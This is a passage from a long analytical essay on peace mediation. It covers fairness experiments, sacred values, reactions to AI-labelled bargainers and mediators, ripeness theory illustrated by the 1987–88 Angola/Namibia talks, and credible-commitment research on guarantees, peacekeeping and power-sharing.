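Here *s* is how strongly the responder cares about retaliating for unkindness, and *f* is the intention factor. The responder refuses if 48*sf* is greater than the 2 they would get by accepting, where 48 is the gap between the payoffs (6) multiplied by what the proposer loses (8). If the alternative was 5/5, *f* is 1 and anyone whose *s* is above 0.042 refuses. If the alternative was 3 for the proposer and 7 for the responder, *f* can fall to a third, and only those whose *s* is above 0.125 refuse.

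The formula predicted behaviour fairly well when the proposer had two options, but less well when there were four. Three of the games with four options included an equal split, so the formula predicted the same refusal rate for all three, but the actual rates ranged from 50 to 62 per cent. People evidently compare an offer with the whole range of possible offers, in a way the formula doesn't capture.

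These percentages would not carry over to a war. The researchers paid only one in ten of the responders, so refusing cost each of them very little on average, while refusing a peace deal can lead to thousands of deaths. The pattern is still relevant to A and B in the previous section. B gains from the 70/55 division but may resent it, knowing that Adjusted Winner would have given both sides 61.8. The Hamburg results suggest that B would resent it less if it understood that equal terms would leave A worse off than fighting. So a mediator who proposes uneven terms has a reason to explain why more even ones were not available.

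### Fair procedures

People also accept disappointing results more readily if they think the process was fair. Korobkin reports a study by E. Allan Lind and colleagues of non-binding arbitration, in which an arbitrator proposes an award and either side can reject it and go to court. Disputants who judged the process fair were significantly more likely to accept the award than those who didn't, even when the awards were equally good. A non-binding award is much like a mediator's settlement proposal, so the study is unusually direct evidence about why people accept such proposals. However, the researchers did not assign people to fair and unfair procedures, and some disputants may have been more trusting from the start, which would make them more likely both to call the process fair and to accept the award.

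How people are treated can matter more than the rules. In an experiment about shoppers who wanted to return goods, the shop assistant's politeness affected whether they would come back much more than the generosity of the refund policy did. In another study, workers who felt their employer had treated them respectfully during their dismissal were less likely to take legal action.

Albin and Druckman argued that fair procedures in peace talks led to equal terms. The arbitration study suggests that a fair procedure also makes people more willing to accept terms that aren't especially good for them. A mediator could abuse this effect by using a courteous process to get a weaker party to accept a bad deal.

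### Sacred values

Mediators often try to rescue a proposal by adding money or other benefits. This works if the party is weighing gains against losses, but some people treat the disputed issue as a sacred value, which they would refuse to trade for peace no matter how much their people stood to gain.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how such people react to hypothetical peace deals. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its ally Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in question. The researchers classed 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and about 80 per cent of the refugees as moral absolutists because they rejected any trade at all.

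A third of the participants, chosen at random, read a deal that required a painful compromise. Another third read the same deal with a material benefit added, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession by the other side. Each group of participants took part in two such experiments, including these:

| Participants | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays every Palestinian family $1,000 a year for a decade | Israel formally renounces its sacred right to the West Bank |
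| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for a century | Palestinians renounce their sacred right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for a century | Israel renounces its sacred right to the West Bank |

Participants who were not absolutists opposed the deal less when it came with an added benefit, but the benefit made absolutists angrier and increased their support for violent opposition to the deal. The source of the money doesn't seem to explain this, because American or European funding provoked the same reaction as deals in which Israel would pay. Some versions offered a life of peace and prosperity, free from the threat of violence, instead of money.

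The symbolic concessions reduced the absolutists' opposition, although they added nothing practical. Under the settlers' deal, for instance, Israel already would not take in any refugees, so the Palestinians would be renouncing a right that the deal gave them no way to use. That concession cut the odds that a settler would express intense support for a violent response by three quarters. Among the Palestinian students, an Israeli concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust.

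The symbolic concessions did not make the absolutists any more confident that the deal would be carried out successfully. This makes it hard to explain the effect by saying that they took a concession as a sign the other side was serious about peace. Ginges and colleagues argue that people can accept a loss over something sacred more easily if the adversary suffers a similar loss.

In interviews in June 2006, a Palestinian and an Israeli politician each said that negotiation could follow an acknowledgement from the other side. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader, said that talks about the refugees' right of return could begin once Israel apologised for the Palestinians' tragedy in 1948. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state.

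The effect of material benefits appeared in several experiments on both sides of the conflict, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers measured anger and support for violence, and nobody had to vote on a deal or live with one, so absolutists who became less angry might still reject a real offer. The findings also give no reason to stop offering money in general, since it reduced opposition among people who weren't absolutists. But the same population contains both groups, and a payment that wins over the pragmatists may push the absolutists towards violence.

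The scoring methods in the previous section would miss this. They add up points, so an extra billion dollars can only raise a proposal's score. A human or AI mediator that looked for the terms with the highest total would keep adding the benefits that absolutists find most insulting.

### Offers to and from AI

If people judge an offer by its source, they may also treat an AI differently from a person. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested this with 2,234 people in the United States. Groups of three players bargained over how to share 12 points, which were worth real money. Any two players could close a deal and leave the third with nothing, and the points lost value every second. Each group played ten rounds.

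The screen labelled each opponent as "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person. Players didn't know their own labels, so those labelled "AI" had no reason to bargain differently. Any difference in their earnings therefore came from how others treated them.

In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less per round than players labelled Human (£0.73 compared with £0.88). They were left out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. When players labelled Human faced one opponent of each kind, their opening proposals already favoured the human opponent, who was offered an average of 3.3 points compared with 2.4 for the supposed AI. The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

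Players labelled AI also earned less in deals that all three players accepted, so unanimous acceptance does not prove equal treatment. A player offered a poor share had reason to accept it, because the other two could close the deal without them and leave them with nothing.

The researchers told some groups that the AI players were independent agents, and others that they were acting for people who had delegated their decisions. The gap was £0.16 in the first case and £0.15 in the second, so players were not noticeably more generous when a human would receive the money, although the experiment could not quite rule out a small difference. People who send an AI to bargain for them may therefore get less money than if they had bargained themselves, even if the AI bargains exactly as well as they would.

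The AI label does not always have such an effect. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) studied groups in which players chose how much to contribute to a common pot. How much people cooperated depended on what the rest of the group did, not on whether one member was labelled an AI. Players saw only the group's total, so unlike the bargainers, they couldn't treat the supposed AI worse than other members.

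Godazgar and colleagues tested reactions to a party labelled AI, which bargains for a share for itself or its client. They did not test reactions to an AI mediator, which has no share to bargain for. A closer comparison may be *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), in which people read arguments about American policy proposals. The arguments were as persuasive when labelled as the work of an expert AI model as when labelled as the work of a human expert. But the readers were not in a dispute and gave up nothing by agreeing.

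Experiments with actual AI mediators have mostly tested whether the mediator helps, rather than how people react to knowing that it is a machine. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), participants learned in a debriefing at the end which of the others had been AI. *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (2019) paired people from two sides of a political conflict to write a shared story. Of the 48 people who had the automated mediator, 36 thought it was a person. Willingness to compromise did not change among these 48 people or among those with a human mediator. Since most of the 48 didn't know their mediator was a machine, the result is weak evidence of how they would have treated one.

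A direct test would give disputants identical terms and tell some that an AI mediator wrote them and others that a human did. Until such results exist, research on human mediators offers some guidance. An AI mediator should avoid provoking spite as well as a human one does, because accepting its terms doesn't give the enemy a victory. The fear of private information is harder to remove. If one side's ally built the system, or the other side suspects that it did, the terms may look like an enemy's offer.

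## Ripeness: when parties are ready to settle

Warring parties sometimes accept terms that they rejected years earlier. Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, distinguishes two schools of thought about how conflicts end. The first emphasizes the substance of the proposals and holds that the parties settle when somebody finds terms that suit them both. The second, to which Zartman belongs, emphasizes timing. It holds that the parties settle when they can't get what they want on their own and the attempt has become painful, and that they then seize on proposals that have usually been around for a long time. Zartman accepts that the terms matter, but thinks that even good ones achieve nothing until the moment is ripe.

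### What makes a conflict ripe

By Zartman's definition, a conflict is ripe for negotiations to begin if the parties perceive both of the following:

- A mutually hurting stalemate: neither side can escalate its way to victory, and the deadlock hurts both, though not necessarily equally or for the same reasons.
- A way out: each side senses that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is willing to look for one too. Neither needs to have particular terms in mind.

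Ripeness in this sense is necessary for serious negotiations to begin, but it isn't sufficient, because one of the parties or a mediator still has to act on the opportunity.

A mutually hurting stalemate depends on the parties' perception, not the military balance. It exists if both sides feel trapped, even on flimsy evidence, but not if the generals on one side think they are about to win, however obvious the deadlock looks to outsiders. The talks that ended apartheid in South Africa began because both sides feared a catastrophe that had not yet happened.

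A single battle can change both sides' minds. In November 1989 the FMLN guerrillas in El Salvador launched their largest offensive of the war and fought their way into the capital. Zartman quotes the United Nations mediator Alvaro de Soto, who thought the guerrillas had learned from the offensive that they couldn't spark a popular uprising, and the country's elites had learned that the army couldn't defend them.

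### The same terms before and after a stalemate

In the four-issue example, suppose A believes that fighting on is worth 85 points, and B's outside option is worth 40. If B gets exactly 40 points, A can get at most 82.2, so no mediator can find a division that satisfies both.

A's 85 might come from a 95 per cent chance of winning everything, minus 10 points for its losses in the war. After a year of inconclusive battles, A may put its chance at only 70 per cent, which makes fighting worth 60 to it. The equal deal gives each side 61.8 points, so A would have rejected it a year earlier, but both sides would now gain by signing it on the same terms.

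The deadlock also has to hurt. If the front went so quiet that A lost nothing by fighting on, a 70 per cent chance of winning would be worth 70 points, and A would refuse the equal deal. Even if A were still 95 per cent sure of victory, it would accept the deal if the losses it expected from fighting on rose from 10 points to 35.

The way out matters because a party may wrongly believe that no acceptable deal exists. Suppose A values fighting at 60 points and believes that B would insist on at least 70. The best A could then hope for is 52, so it sees no point in talking, even though B would actually settle for 40.

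A mediator who proposed the equal deal a year too early would therefore fail with the same text that later succeeded. Acceptance depends partly on timing, so it is an unreliable measure of how good a proposal is.

### Angola and Namibia, 1987 to 1988

In the 1980s South Africa ruled Namibia, although the United Nations Security Council had adopted a plan for the territory's independence, Resolution 435. In neighboring Angola, Cuban troops and Soviet weapons supported a Marxist government against UNITA, a rebel movement that South Africa and the United States backed. Since 1981 Chester Crocker, the American assistant secretary of state for Africa, had pushed for a trade in which South Africa would leave Namibia and Cuba would leave Angola. In mid-1987 the Angolan government was still offering mainly to move Cuban troops from the south of the country to the north.

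Crocker described what happened next in an oral history, *Assistant Secretary Chester Arthur Crocker* (Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, 2011). In the autumn of 1987 the Angolan army attacked UNITA in the south-east, in an offensive that Soviet commanders had organised, and lost several brigades' worth of armour and other equipment. South African forces pushed on to the town of Cuito Cuanavale and shelled it for weeks, but decided not to take it because they would then have had to defend it. Cuba reinforced the town and has celebrated the battle as a victory ever since, though Crocker calls it a stalemate.

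Fidel Castro then doubled the Cuban force to about 50,000 and moved part of it towards the Namibian border. Crocker compared the Cuban and South African armies to scorpions in a bottle. The South Africans had better artillery and were formidable on the ground, while the Cubans had better aircraft and air defences. Whichever army advanced would have stretched its supply lines and exposed itself to the other's strengths.

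The deadlock hurt both Cuba and South Africa. In an earlier interview, Yale-UN Oral History's *Professor Chester Crocker* (1998), Crocker said that Angola strained Cuba's manpower more than Vietnam had strained America's, and that Cuban soldiers were bringing home diseases and tales of corruption. South Africa faced sanctions, and its white conscripts disliked serving in border wars.

Cuba joined the talks in January 1988 and accepted the principle that all its troops would leave. Delegations from all three governments first met face to face in London in May. They settled nothing, but the Cuban and South African military chiefs talked upstairs for two hours. A second round in Cairo in June went badly, with ministers making long speeches at each other. Soon afterwards the two armies clashed near the Calueque dam, just north of the Namibian border. Both took losses and pulled back, and they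 fought no more major battles.

Crocker's team wanted the parties to recognise the stalemate but avoided the word, because the parties would have suspected the Americans of trying to weaken their resistance.

The way out became visible in July, on Governors Island in New York harbour. The head of the Cuban delegation, Carlos Aldana, told Crocker over lunch that it would be a proud day when the last Cuban soldier came home, with Namibia independent and Angola safe from South African attack. Crocker answered that the South Africans would never believe this from an American, and urged him to repeat it to the full meeting, which he did. The South Africans asked for a break to consider it, and the head of their delegation said their own president wouldn't believe it second-hand either.

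On 20 July the three governments announced principles for a settlement. *Angola/Namibia*, a report from the time, lists fourteen of them, along with the difficult issues that remained. The hardest was the timetable for Cuban withdrawal. Angola and Cuba had offered four years, and in August South Africa demanded about seven months. In November the three governments agreed on thirty months, close to the midpoint, with many of the troops leaving early. They signed in New York on 22 December 1988, and the Cubans left ahead of schedule. The agreement did not cover Angola's civil war, which continued.

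Crocker had been proposing the settlement's central trade for seven years, which is good evidence for the timing school. But the parties also needed terms that both could present as a success. Cuba could claim to have protected Angola and helped free Namibia. South Africa could say the Cubans were going home and that Namibia's liberation movement, SWAPO, had not won by force.

The case is weaker as evidence that the stalemate caused the settlement. In August 1987, before the disastrous offensive, Castro sent word through an American visitor that he wanted to join the talks. Crocker came to believe that Castro sent more troops so that he could leave with honour. If so, Cuba wanted a way out before it helped to create the stalemate. The Soviet Union was also becoming more cooperative under Mikhail Gorbachev, and President Reagan's term was running out. Crocker is not an entirely independent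 witness either, because Zartman thanks him for help with *Ripeness*, and Crocker quotes Zartman on the sources of a mediator's leverage.

### Recognising a ripe moment in time

In his memoir, Crocker wrote that the situation "ripened" in the second half of 1987. But in the ADST interviews he says that until at least July 1988 his team didn't know whether the Cubans were building up their forces to win or to leave. If the mediator couldn't be sure for months, ripeness may be of little use to anyone who has to decide when to act.

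Several scholars, including Walter, have called ripeness theory circular, since it seems to class a moment as ripe if talks succeed and unripe if they fail. Zartman replies that researchers can look for evidence of ripeness before anyone knows the outcome. They can check whether leaders describe the war as painful and unwinnable, whether casualties and costs support this, and whether each side says it could make a deal with the other. He concedes that the theory can't predict when a ripe moment will arrive. O'Kane (2006), in *When Can Conflicts Be Resolved?*, rejects even the weaker claim that it helps predict when conflicts are ripe. Using the Northern Ireland peace process as a case study, he argues that both the theory and the information needed to apply it are too subjective.

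Experienced officials read the signs of ripeness differently. The American secretary of state James Baker visited Belgrade in June 1991 and concluded that Yugoslavia's leaders did not yet feel enough urgency and danger to hold a serious dialogue. Richard Holbrooke, who later led the American team that negotiated an end to the Bosnian war, called that conclusion "a crucial misreading".

The word "serious" creates a further difficulty. Zartman excludes talks that a party enters only to rest, rearm or please outsiders, but admits that sincere and insincere motives may be impossible to tell apart at the outset. A defender of the theory can therefore dismiss any talks that open without a stalemate as not serious. Zartman also mentions a few exceptions. He thinks the Madrid peace talks on the Middle East, for example, came about more because of an attractive prospect than because of a painful deadlock.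 If he is right about Madrid, a hurting stalemate makes talks more likely but isn't necessary.

### When pain hardens resolve

Suffering can also make people fight harder. During the Iran hostage crisis, American officials expected pressure to make Iran negotiate. Zartman cites research suggesting that Iran's leaders instead held out because they took the pressure as proof that the United States had not repented. He suggests that parties like these become ready to settle when their opponent admits a wrong or shows that it is suffering too. Similarly, Ginges and colleagues found that offers of money made moral absolutists angrier, while symbolic concessions made them calmer.

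Zartman replies that some resistance is normal because parties try to break out of a deadlock before they accept it. Ripe moments are rarer with true believers, he says, but they do come, because even true believers have material needs. He concedes that the theory doesn't predict when a party will stop trying to break out and give in. A mediator therefore can't judge from the amount of suffering alone how close the parties are to talking.

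### Statistical tests

*Battle Stalemates and Rebel Negotiation Attempts in Civil Wars* tests the idea on monthly data for 63 pairs of governments and rebel groups that fought in Africa between 1997 and 2010. The more battles ended in a draw, the sooner the rebels proposed negotiations. But only rebel victories, not draws, predicted when formal talks began. The paper's explanation is that the two sides see a draw differently. Rebels learn from it that they can resist the state but probably can't defeat it, which makes it a good time to seek a compromise. A government seems to feel pressure to talk only when it is losing ground.

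These results support Zartman's emphasis on perception, since the same drawn battle affects the two sides differently. They give less support to the idea that a visible deadlock makes both sides willing to negotiate. Zartman also describes the hurting stalemate as a moment when the stronger side is losing strength and the weaker side is gaining it, which would fit the finding about rebel victories. But a theory that fits both draws and victories is hard to prove wrong.

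A stronger challenge comes from *Words of War* (2025), in which the political scientist Eric Min analyses 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He finds that talks are more likely to be sincere when the fighting has clearly favoured one side.

The four-issue example shows how both patterns can occur. No deal was possible when A's outside option was 85 and B's was 40. A stalemate that lowers A's figure to 60 makes a deal possible. So does a string of defeats that lowers B's figure to 30, because A can then get as much as 86.7. Either change is enough because it makes the two sides' expectations compatible. But after the stalemate A would accept an equal division, whereas after B's defeats A would still refuse anything below 85. A mediator who wants an even-handed settlement therefore has more reason to hope for a stalemate than one who would be satisfied with any settlement.

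*Outside the Battlefield*, a statistical study of negotiations in civil conflicts, finds that weariness with fighting may bring parties to the table, but that a successful settlement depends mainly on cohesion within each party. Each party has to convince the other that it can make its own side comply.

Zartman answers that he meant only to explain how negotiations begin. To reach a settlement, he argues, the parties need a new motive to replace the stalemate, the prospect of a better future, which he calls a mutually enticing opportunity. Without it, they may agree to stop shooting but resolve nothing, as in the 1994 ceasefire over Nagorno-Karabakh. Once talks have begun, then, the content of the proposals becomes decisive again.

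### Readiness theory

Pruitt's *Whither Ripeness Theory?* reworks the theory to describe each party separately and in degrees. A party's readiness depends on its motivation to end the conflict and its optimism that negotiations will succeed. These correspond roughly to the hurting stalemate and the way out, but Pruitt lets them rise and fall separately on each side, while Zartman treats ripeness as a single state that both sides either share or don't.

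This describes the Angolan case better. Cuba was motivated early. South Africa's delegation included people who hoped the talks would fail, and according to Crocker it had no unified view until August 1988 or later. The main change on Governors Island was in South Africa's optimism, which rose after Aldana convinced its delegates that Cuba really wanted to leave. Measuring each side separately also helps a mediator decide which side to focus on. In the four-issue example, B would have accepted the equal deal from the start, so only A's beliefs needed to change. *Ripeness and Readiness Theories in International Conflict Resolution* (Cantekin, 2016) suggests using readiness theory to understand each party and then ripeness theory to see how the two parties fit together.

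Pruitt (2015) compared the negotiations that led to the Oslo accord between Israel and the Palestinians, the end of apartheid and the Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland. He concluded that parties enter negotiations only if they have both motivation and optimism, unless outsiders put them under overwhelming pressure. All three negotiations produced an agreement, so the comparison can't show how often equally ready parties failed to reach one. According to a summary of Pruitt's earlier work by GSDRC, a research service for development agencies, his readiness theory shares two weaknesses with the original ripeness theory. Both concentrate on conflicts between two parties, although many wars have more, and both are better at explaining past peace processes than at predicting new ones.

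### Before the moment is ripe

Many people can die while mediators wait for ripeness, and officials can use the concept as an excuse for doing nothing. Zartman admits that his theory has grim implications. If only a painful deadlock leads to talks, negotiation is unlikely to prevent a war, and a mediator who wants talks sooner may have to make the war worse. Outsiders have sometimes done so deliberately to bring about a stalemate, as when the United States armed Israel during the 1973 war and NATO bombed Serb positions in Bosnia in 1995.

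Mediators have gentler options. If a deadlock already exists, they can try to persuade the parties that it will not break and is hurting them badly. If not, Crocker advises mediators to prepare for one. A mediator can become the channel the parties rely on, establish basic principles, and suggest new ideas while keeping them flexible and avoiding early arguments over detail. Zartman adds that the mediator can help each party build support for a settlement among its own people.

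Pressing for formal talks too soon is risky because a party can use the pause to prepare for more fighting. In *Words of War*, Min compared the 60 days before and after each of 143 rounds of talks that failed to end a war. After the talks, the fighting tended to shift in favour of the country that had originally been attacked, which Min attributes to the time it gained to mobilise. The shift was at least twice as large after a war's first failed round as after later ones. Min found no such shift around randomly chosen dates, so the passage of time alone doesn't explain it. But a country may ask for talks because it knows reinforcements are on the way, in which case the talks partly reflect the coming shift rather than cause it.

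Fighting also falls less during talks that outsiders arrange. These talks coincided with 6 per cent fewer battles, compared with 43 per cent fewer during talks that the warring states arranged themselves. Min's explanation is that states that organise their own talks are more likely to want peace.

Suggesting terms early seems much less risky than convening talks early. The parties in southern Africa resisted Crocker's trade for years, and it was still available when they wanted it. A complete plan can cause more trouble. When South Africa arrived in Geneva in August 1988 with a full settlement, including the seven-month deadline, the Cubans and Angolans took it as a stunt and asked for a recess. The mediators needed several days to calm the delegations and get them to agree on a de facto ceasefire, and agreement on the timetable took another three months.

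## Credible commitment: whether each side can trust the terms to be kept

Two sides in a war may both prefer the proposed terms to more fighting and still not sign, because one expects the other to break the deal. A credible commitment is a promise the other side can believe because breaking it would be impossible or would harm the side that made it. Warring parties often have no way to make such a promise.

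### Why a deal that both sides prefer to war can fail

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders ever fight, since war is destructive and some division of the stakes would usually leave both sides better off. Part of his answer is that leaders know things about their own strength that the enemy doesn't, and have reasons to lie about them. The rest is that a side may be unable to bind itself to a deal it will later have reason to break, even when nobody is lying or mistaken.

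In a simplified version of his argument, two states, one declining and one rising, have to share 100 points a year for ten years. If they fight now, the declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning everything, but from next year its chance will be only 30 per cent. Fighting takes 50 points from each side. Fighting now is therefore worth 650 points to the declining state (70 per cent of 1,000, minus 50) and 250 to the rising one. A deal that gave the declining state 68 points every year would be worth 680 to it and 320 to its rival, so both would prefer the deal to war.

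But a year from now the rising state could threaten a war it would probably win, and leave the declining state with as little as 220 points for the remaining nine years. Even if the declining state got all 100 points in the first year, its total would be only 320, so it does better by attacking at once.

The same problem arises when the two sides are disputing a source of military power. In Fearon's example, Finland refused in 1939 to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. In the four-issue example, Adjusted Winner gives B about a quarter of the security posts. The points measure how much each side wants the posts, but not how transferring them would change the odds in a later war.

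Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things nobody can divide are really commitment problems too. Two sides could draw lots for a hilltop fort, with odds that matched their chances in battle, and avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser of the draw would still have an army and a reason to attack, so neither side could be sure the other would accept the result.

### Disarming after a civil war

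Walter applied this reasoning to civil wars. States that make peace can withdraw behind their borders and keep their armies, so if one cheats, the other is often no worse off than before it signed. But a government and a rebel movement that settle have to form one state with one army, so each side gives up the forces it could use to punish cheating or survive an attack.

Walter also thought the parties could not make this transition safe by themselves, even by disarming in small matching steps. However slow the schedule, each side eventually becomes unable to defend itself, and its enemy only has to wait until then. New courts and police forces offer little reassurance in the meantime, because they are untested and staffed by former enemies.

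Robert Mugabe, a guerrilla leader in Rhodesia, said in 1977 that he would rather have the guerrillas control the army and Ian Smith, the white prime minister, hold every seat in parliament than have a parliamentary majority while Smith kept the army. Smith had called white control of the army and police during the transition a make-or-break issue.

### How much trust a deal requires

In the four-issue example after the stalemate, fighting on is worth 60 points to A and 40 to B, so both prefer the equal deal of 61.8 points each. But suppose A could get 80 points by attacking after B has disarmed. A would then gain from signing the deal and gain again from breaking it. A guarantor who could reduce A's payoff from the attack by 20 points would remove the temptation, because breaking the deal would leave A with 60 points, less than the 61.8 from keeping it.

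B may not know how tempted A will be. Let *q* be the probability, in B's judgement, that A will keep the terms. If A cheats, B ends up with only 10 points. The deal is therefore worth

61.8*q* + 10(1 − *q*)

to B, which signs only if this is at least 40. That requires *q* to be at least 30/51.8, or 58 per cent. Now suppose an outside force couldn't prevent an attack but could protect B well enough to leave it with 30 points. The threshold falls to 10/31.8, or 31 per cent. If B thinks there is an even chance that A will comply, it refuses the deal without the guarantee and signs with it, although the division of the four issues is exactly the same.

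A has to trust B as well. If being cheated would also leave A with 10 points, A needs to be about 97 per cent sure that B will keep the terms, because the equal deal is worth only 1.8 points more to A than fighting. Walter writes that a disarmament plan that is 95 per cent risk-free may look acceptable on paper but not to the people who have to disarm. In this example A would be right to refuse such a plan, because it is worth 59.2 points to A, less than fighting.

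| Deal (A/B) | Points left to a side that is cheated | Trust A needs | Trust B needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61.8/61.8 | 10 | 97% | 58% |
| 61.8/61.8 | 30 | 94% | 31% |
| 70/55 | 10 | 83% | 67% |
| 70/55 | 30 | 75% | 40% |

The uneven deal requires less trust from A and more from B. A mediator who can't find a guarantor may have a better chance with it, because A is unlikely to be 97 per cent sure that an enemy will keep the terms.

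### Guarantees in 41 civil wars

Walter tested her theory on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. She defined a guarantee as an outside power's explicit or implicit promise to protect the parties while they carried out the treaty. The weakest guarantees required only a formal public promise, the middle grade required at least 500 soldiers, and the strongest required at least 10,000.

All six wars with a guarantee ended in a settlement that lasted at least five years, compared with only two of the 35 wars without one. Many of those 35 never reached serious talks, so it is fairer to compare only the wars that did. There were 17 of these, six with a guarantee and 11 without, and nine of the 11 failed to produce a lasting settlement.

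Among the 17 wars, success correlated with guarantees at 0.78, with military stalemate at 0.49, and with the presence of a mediator hardly at all (−0.06). Walter concluded that mediators are only as effective as the guarantees their home states will offer. On this view, Lord Carrington's success in the Rhodesian talks depended less on his skill than on Britain's willingness to send 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers and keep them there until a new government was in place. The guerrillas signed only after Britain agreed to this.

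The two settlements that held without a guarantee were in Colombia (1958) and Yemen (1970). Walter argues that the rivals in both countries had no organised armies of their own to disband. They relied on peasant bands or on tribes whose support they had to buy for each operation, so neither side could easily launch a surprise attack. This explanation fits her theory well, but she offered it after seeing the results.

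Walter's coding of guarantees partly depended on the outcome, which weakens their perfect record as evidence. She counted very large foreign forces as a guarantee "if they brought peace". Both cases in that grade are from Lebanon, in 1958 and 1976, though historians usually date the second war to 1975–1990. In Chad, three African states were supposed to provide a peacekeeping force in 1979, but it did not arrive on schedule and the settlement collapsed. Walter counted Chad as having no guarantee, although a public promise could be enough for her weakest grade. Only six settlements had guarantees, so reclassifying one or two would change their success rate substantially.

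### Do guarantors choose the easy cases?

Outside powers may offer guarantees only when they expect peace to last anyway. If so, guarantees could accompany success without causing it.

Walter replied by looking at how the talks went. If the guaranteed settlements would have succeeded anyway, the parties should have signed as soon as they agreed on the underlying issues, without caring much about protection. But in most of the talks, they settled political and economic questions first and struggled most with security arrangements. In 1985, Uganda's parties agreed on a new army and on how to share the military council. They asked Kenya, Tanzania, Britain and Canada for a peacekeeping force, but Britain and Canada declined, and nobody carried out the terms. Chad's factions formed a government of national unity in November 1979. It had broken down by March 1980, and the neutral force had not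 arrived on schedule.

In a second paper, which Kane summarises, Walter followed the same 17 negotiations more closely and found that the parties carried out their agreements as foreign forces arrived and stopped as those forces left.

These cases show that the parties wanted protection, but don't fully answer the objection. Britain and Canada may have stayed out of Uganda because they saw that the agreement was likely to fail. Troops may also leave a country because the peace is already breaking down.

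Fortna, in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, tackled the problem by studying where peacekeepers go. She examined 115 periods of peace in or after civil wars and followed them to the end of 1999. At first sight, peacekeeping made almost no difference. War resumed in 42 per cent of the cases without peacekeepers and 39 per cent of those with them. The results varied by type of mission:

| Type of mission | Cases | War resumed |
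|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 42% |
| Unarmed observers | 8 | 25% |
| Traditional (lightly armed troops) | 13 | 46% |
| Multidimensional (troops plus civilians who monitor elections, police and human rights) | 7 | 29% |
| Enforcement (troops with a mandate to impose peace) | 13 | 46% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The comparison may also understate how much peacekeepers help, because peace is usually more stable after one side has won, and the United Nations rarely sends a mission after a victory. Among wars since 1989 that ended without a clear winner, fighting resumed in 8 of the 16 without United Nations peacekeepers and 8 of the 23 with them.

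Fortna then tested which features of a war predicted whether peacekeepers would be sent. After the Cold War, peacekeepers who needed the parties' consent were much less likely to go where one side had won. They were also less likely to go where the parties had signed a formal treaty than where they had only an informal truce. The treaty finding weakened when she separated United Nations missions from others, but she found no sign that peacekeepers preferred places with a treaty. In these respects they went to the harder cases, so simply comparing places with and without peacekeepers makes peacekeeping look less effective than it is. After controlling for such differences, Fortna concluded that peacekeeping makes an important contribution to keeping the peace.

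This is a better answer than Walter's to the charge that outsiders pick easy cases, but Fortna studied whether peace lasted once the fighting had stopped, not whether the prospect of peacekeepers persuaded anyone to sign. She could control only for what she could measure, and parties who consent to foreign troops may be more serious about peace than those who refuse them, even after equally difficult wars. Only 55 of her cases date from after the Cold War, when most of the missions took place.

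Later research mostly agrees that guarantees help. Kane's 2019 review lists six studies, published between 2001 and 2010, that found evidence that credible third-party guarantees lengthen peace. But Fortna cites an analysis by Amitabh Dubey that found peacekeeping had no significant effect on how long peace lasts, so the results depend partly on which cases and methods researchers choose.

### Monitoring and verification

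A guarantor with troops can punish cheating, while monitors can only detect it. Detection may be enough when each side would keep the terms if it were sure the other was keeping them too. Walter doubted that unarmed observers could do much good. Fortna's raw figures don't support this doubt, since war resumed after only two of the eight observer missions, but eight cases are too few to settle the matter.

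Evidence from ceasefires supports monitoring more strongly. Kane describes another of Fortna's studies, which covered 48 ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to 1997. Ceasefires lasted longer if they included an explicit outside guarantee, international monitors or troops, or a buffer zone. Limits on weapons and the withdrawal of forces from the ceasefire line had no clear effect. Agreements that combined more of the protective measures lasted longer. States can keep their armies after a ceasefire, so these results should be applied to civil wars only with caution.

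Michaela Mattes and Burcu Savun tested similar measures in civil wars. According to Kane, their study of 48 settlements linked longer peace to separating the forces, sealing borders and withdrawing foreign troops. In a second study, of 51 agreements, they found war was less likely to return if third parties monitored compliance, particularly if both sides had to report their military strength and the monitors could check the reports.

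Kane suggests that mediators can learn something from how the parties react to inspection clauses. A side that plans to cheat has a reason to resist inspections. But an honest side may resist them too, because a list of its weapons and positions would help the other side if it attacked. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of bad faith unless the mediator has offered a way to keep that information from the other side.

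### Sharing power

Parties can also protect themselves by dividing power so that neither can use the state against the other. Kane reports two studies by Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie of the same 38 civil war settlements, reached between 1945 and 1998. They distinguished four kinds of power-sharing:

- Political: seats in the cabinet, vetoes, or proportional elections.
- Territorial: autonomy or federalism.
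- Military: a joint army, or separate forces for each group.
- Economic: shares of the resources that the state controls.

The first study, from 2003, found that peace lasted longer when a settlement contained more of these arrangements. The second, from 2005, tested each kind separately. Territorial and military power-sharing predicted longer peace, while political and economic power-sharing did not. The political result surprised Hartzell and Hoddie, since many people take power-sharing to mean a coalition government.

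Their explanation fits the commitment theory. A minister from a rebel movement can do little if the president sends the army against the rebels' home region, but a movement that controls territory or part of the army can defend itself. In the four-issue example, such control would raise the 10 points that B has left after being cheated. Several later studies reached similar results, although one, by Philip Martin in 2013, found that power-sharing in the legislature, such as guaranteed seats, helped in some of its statistical models.

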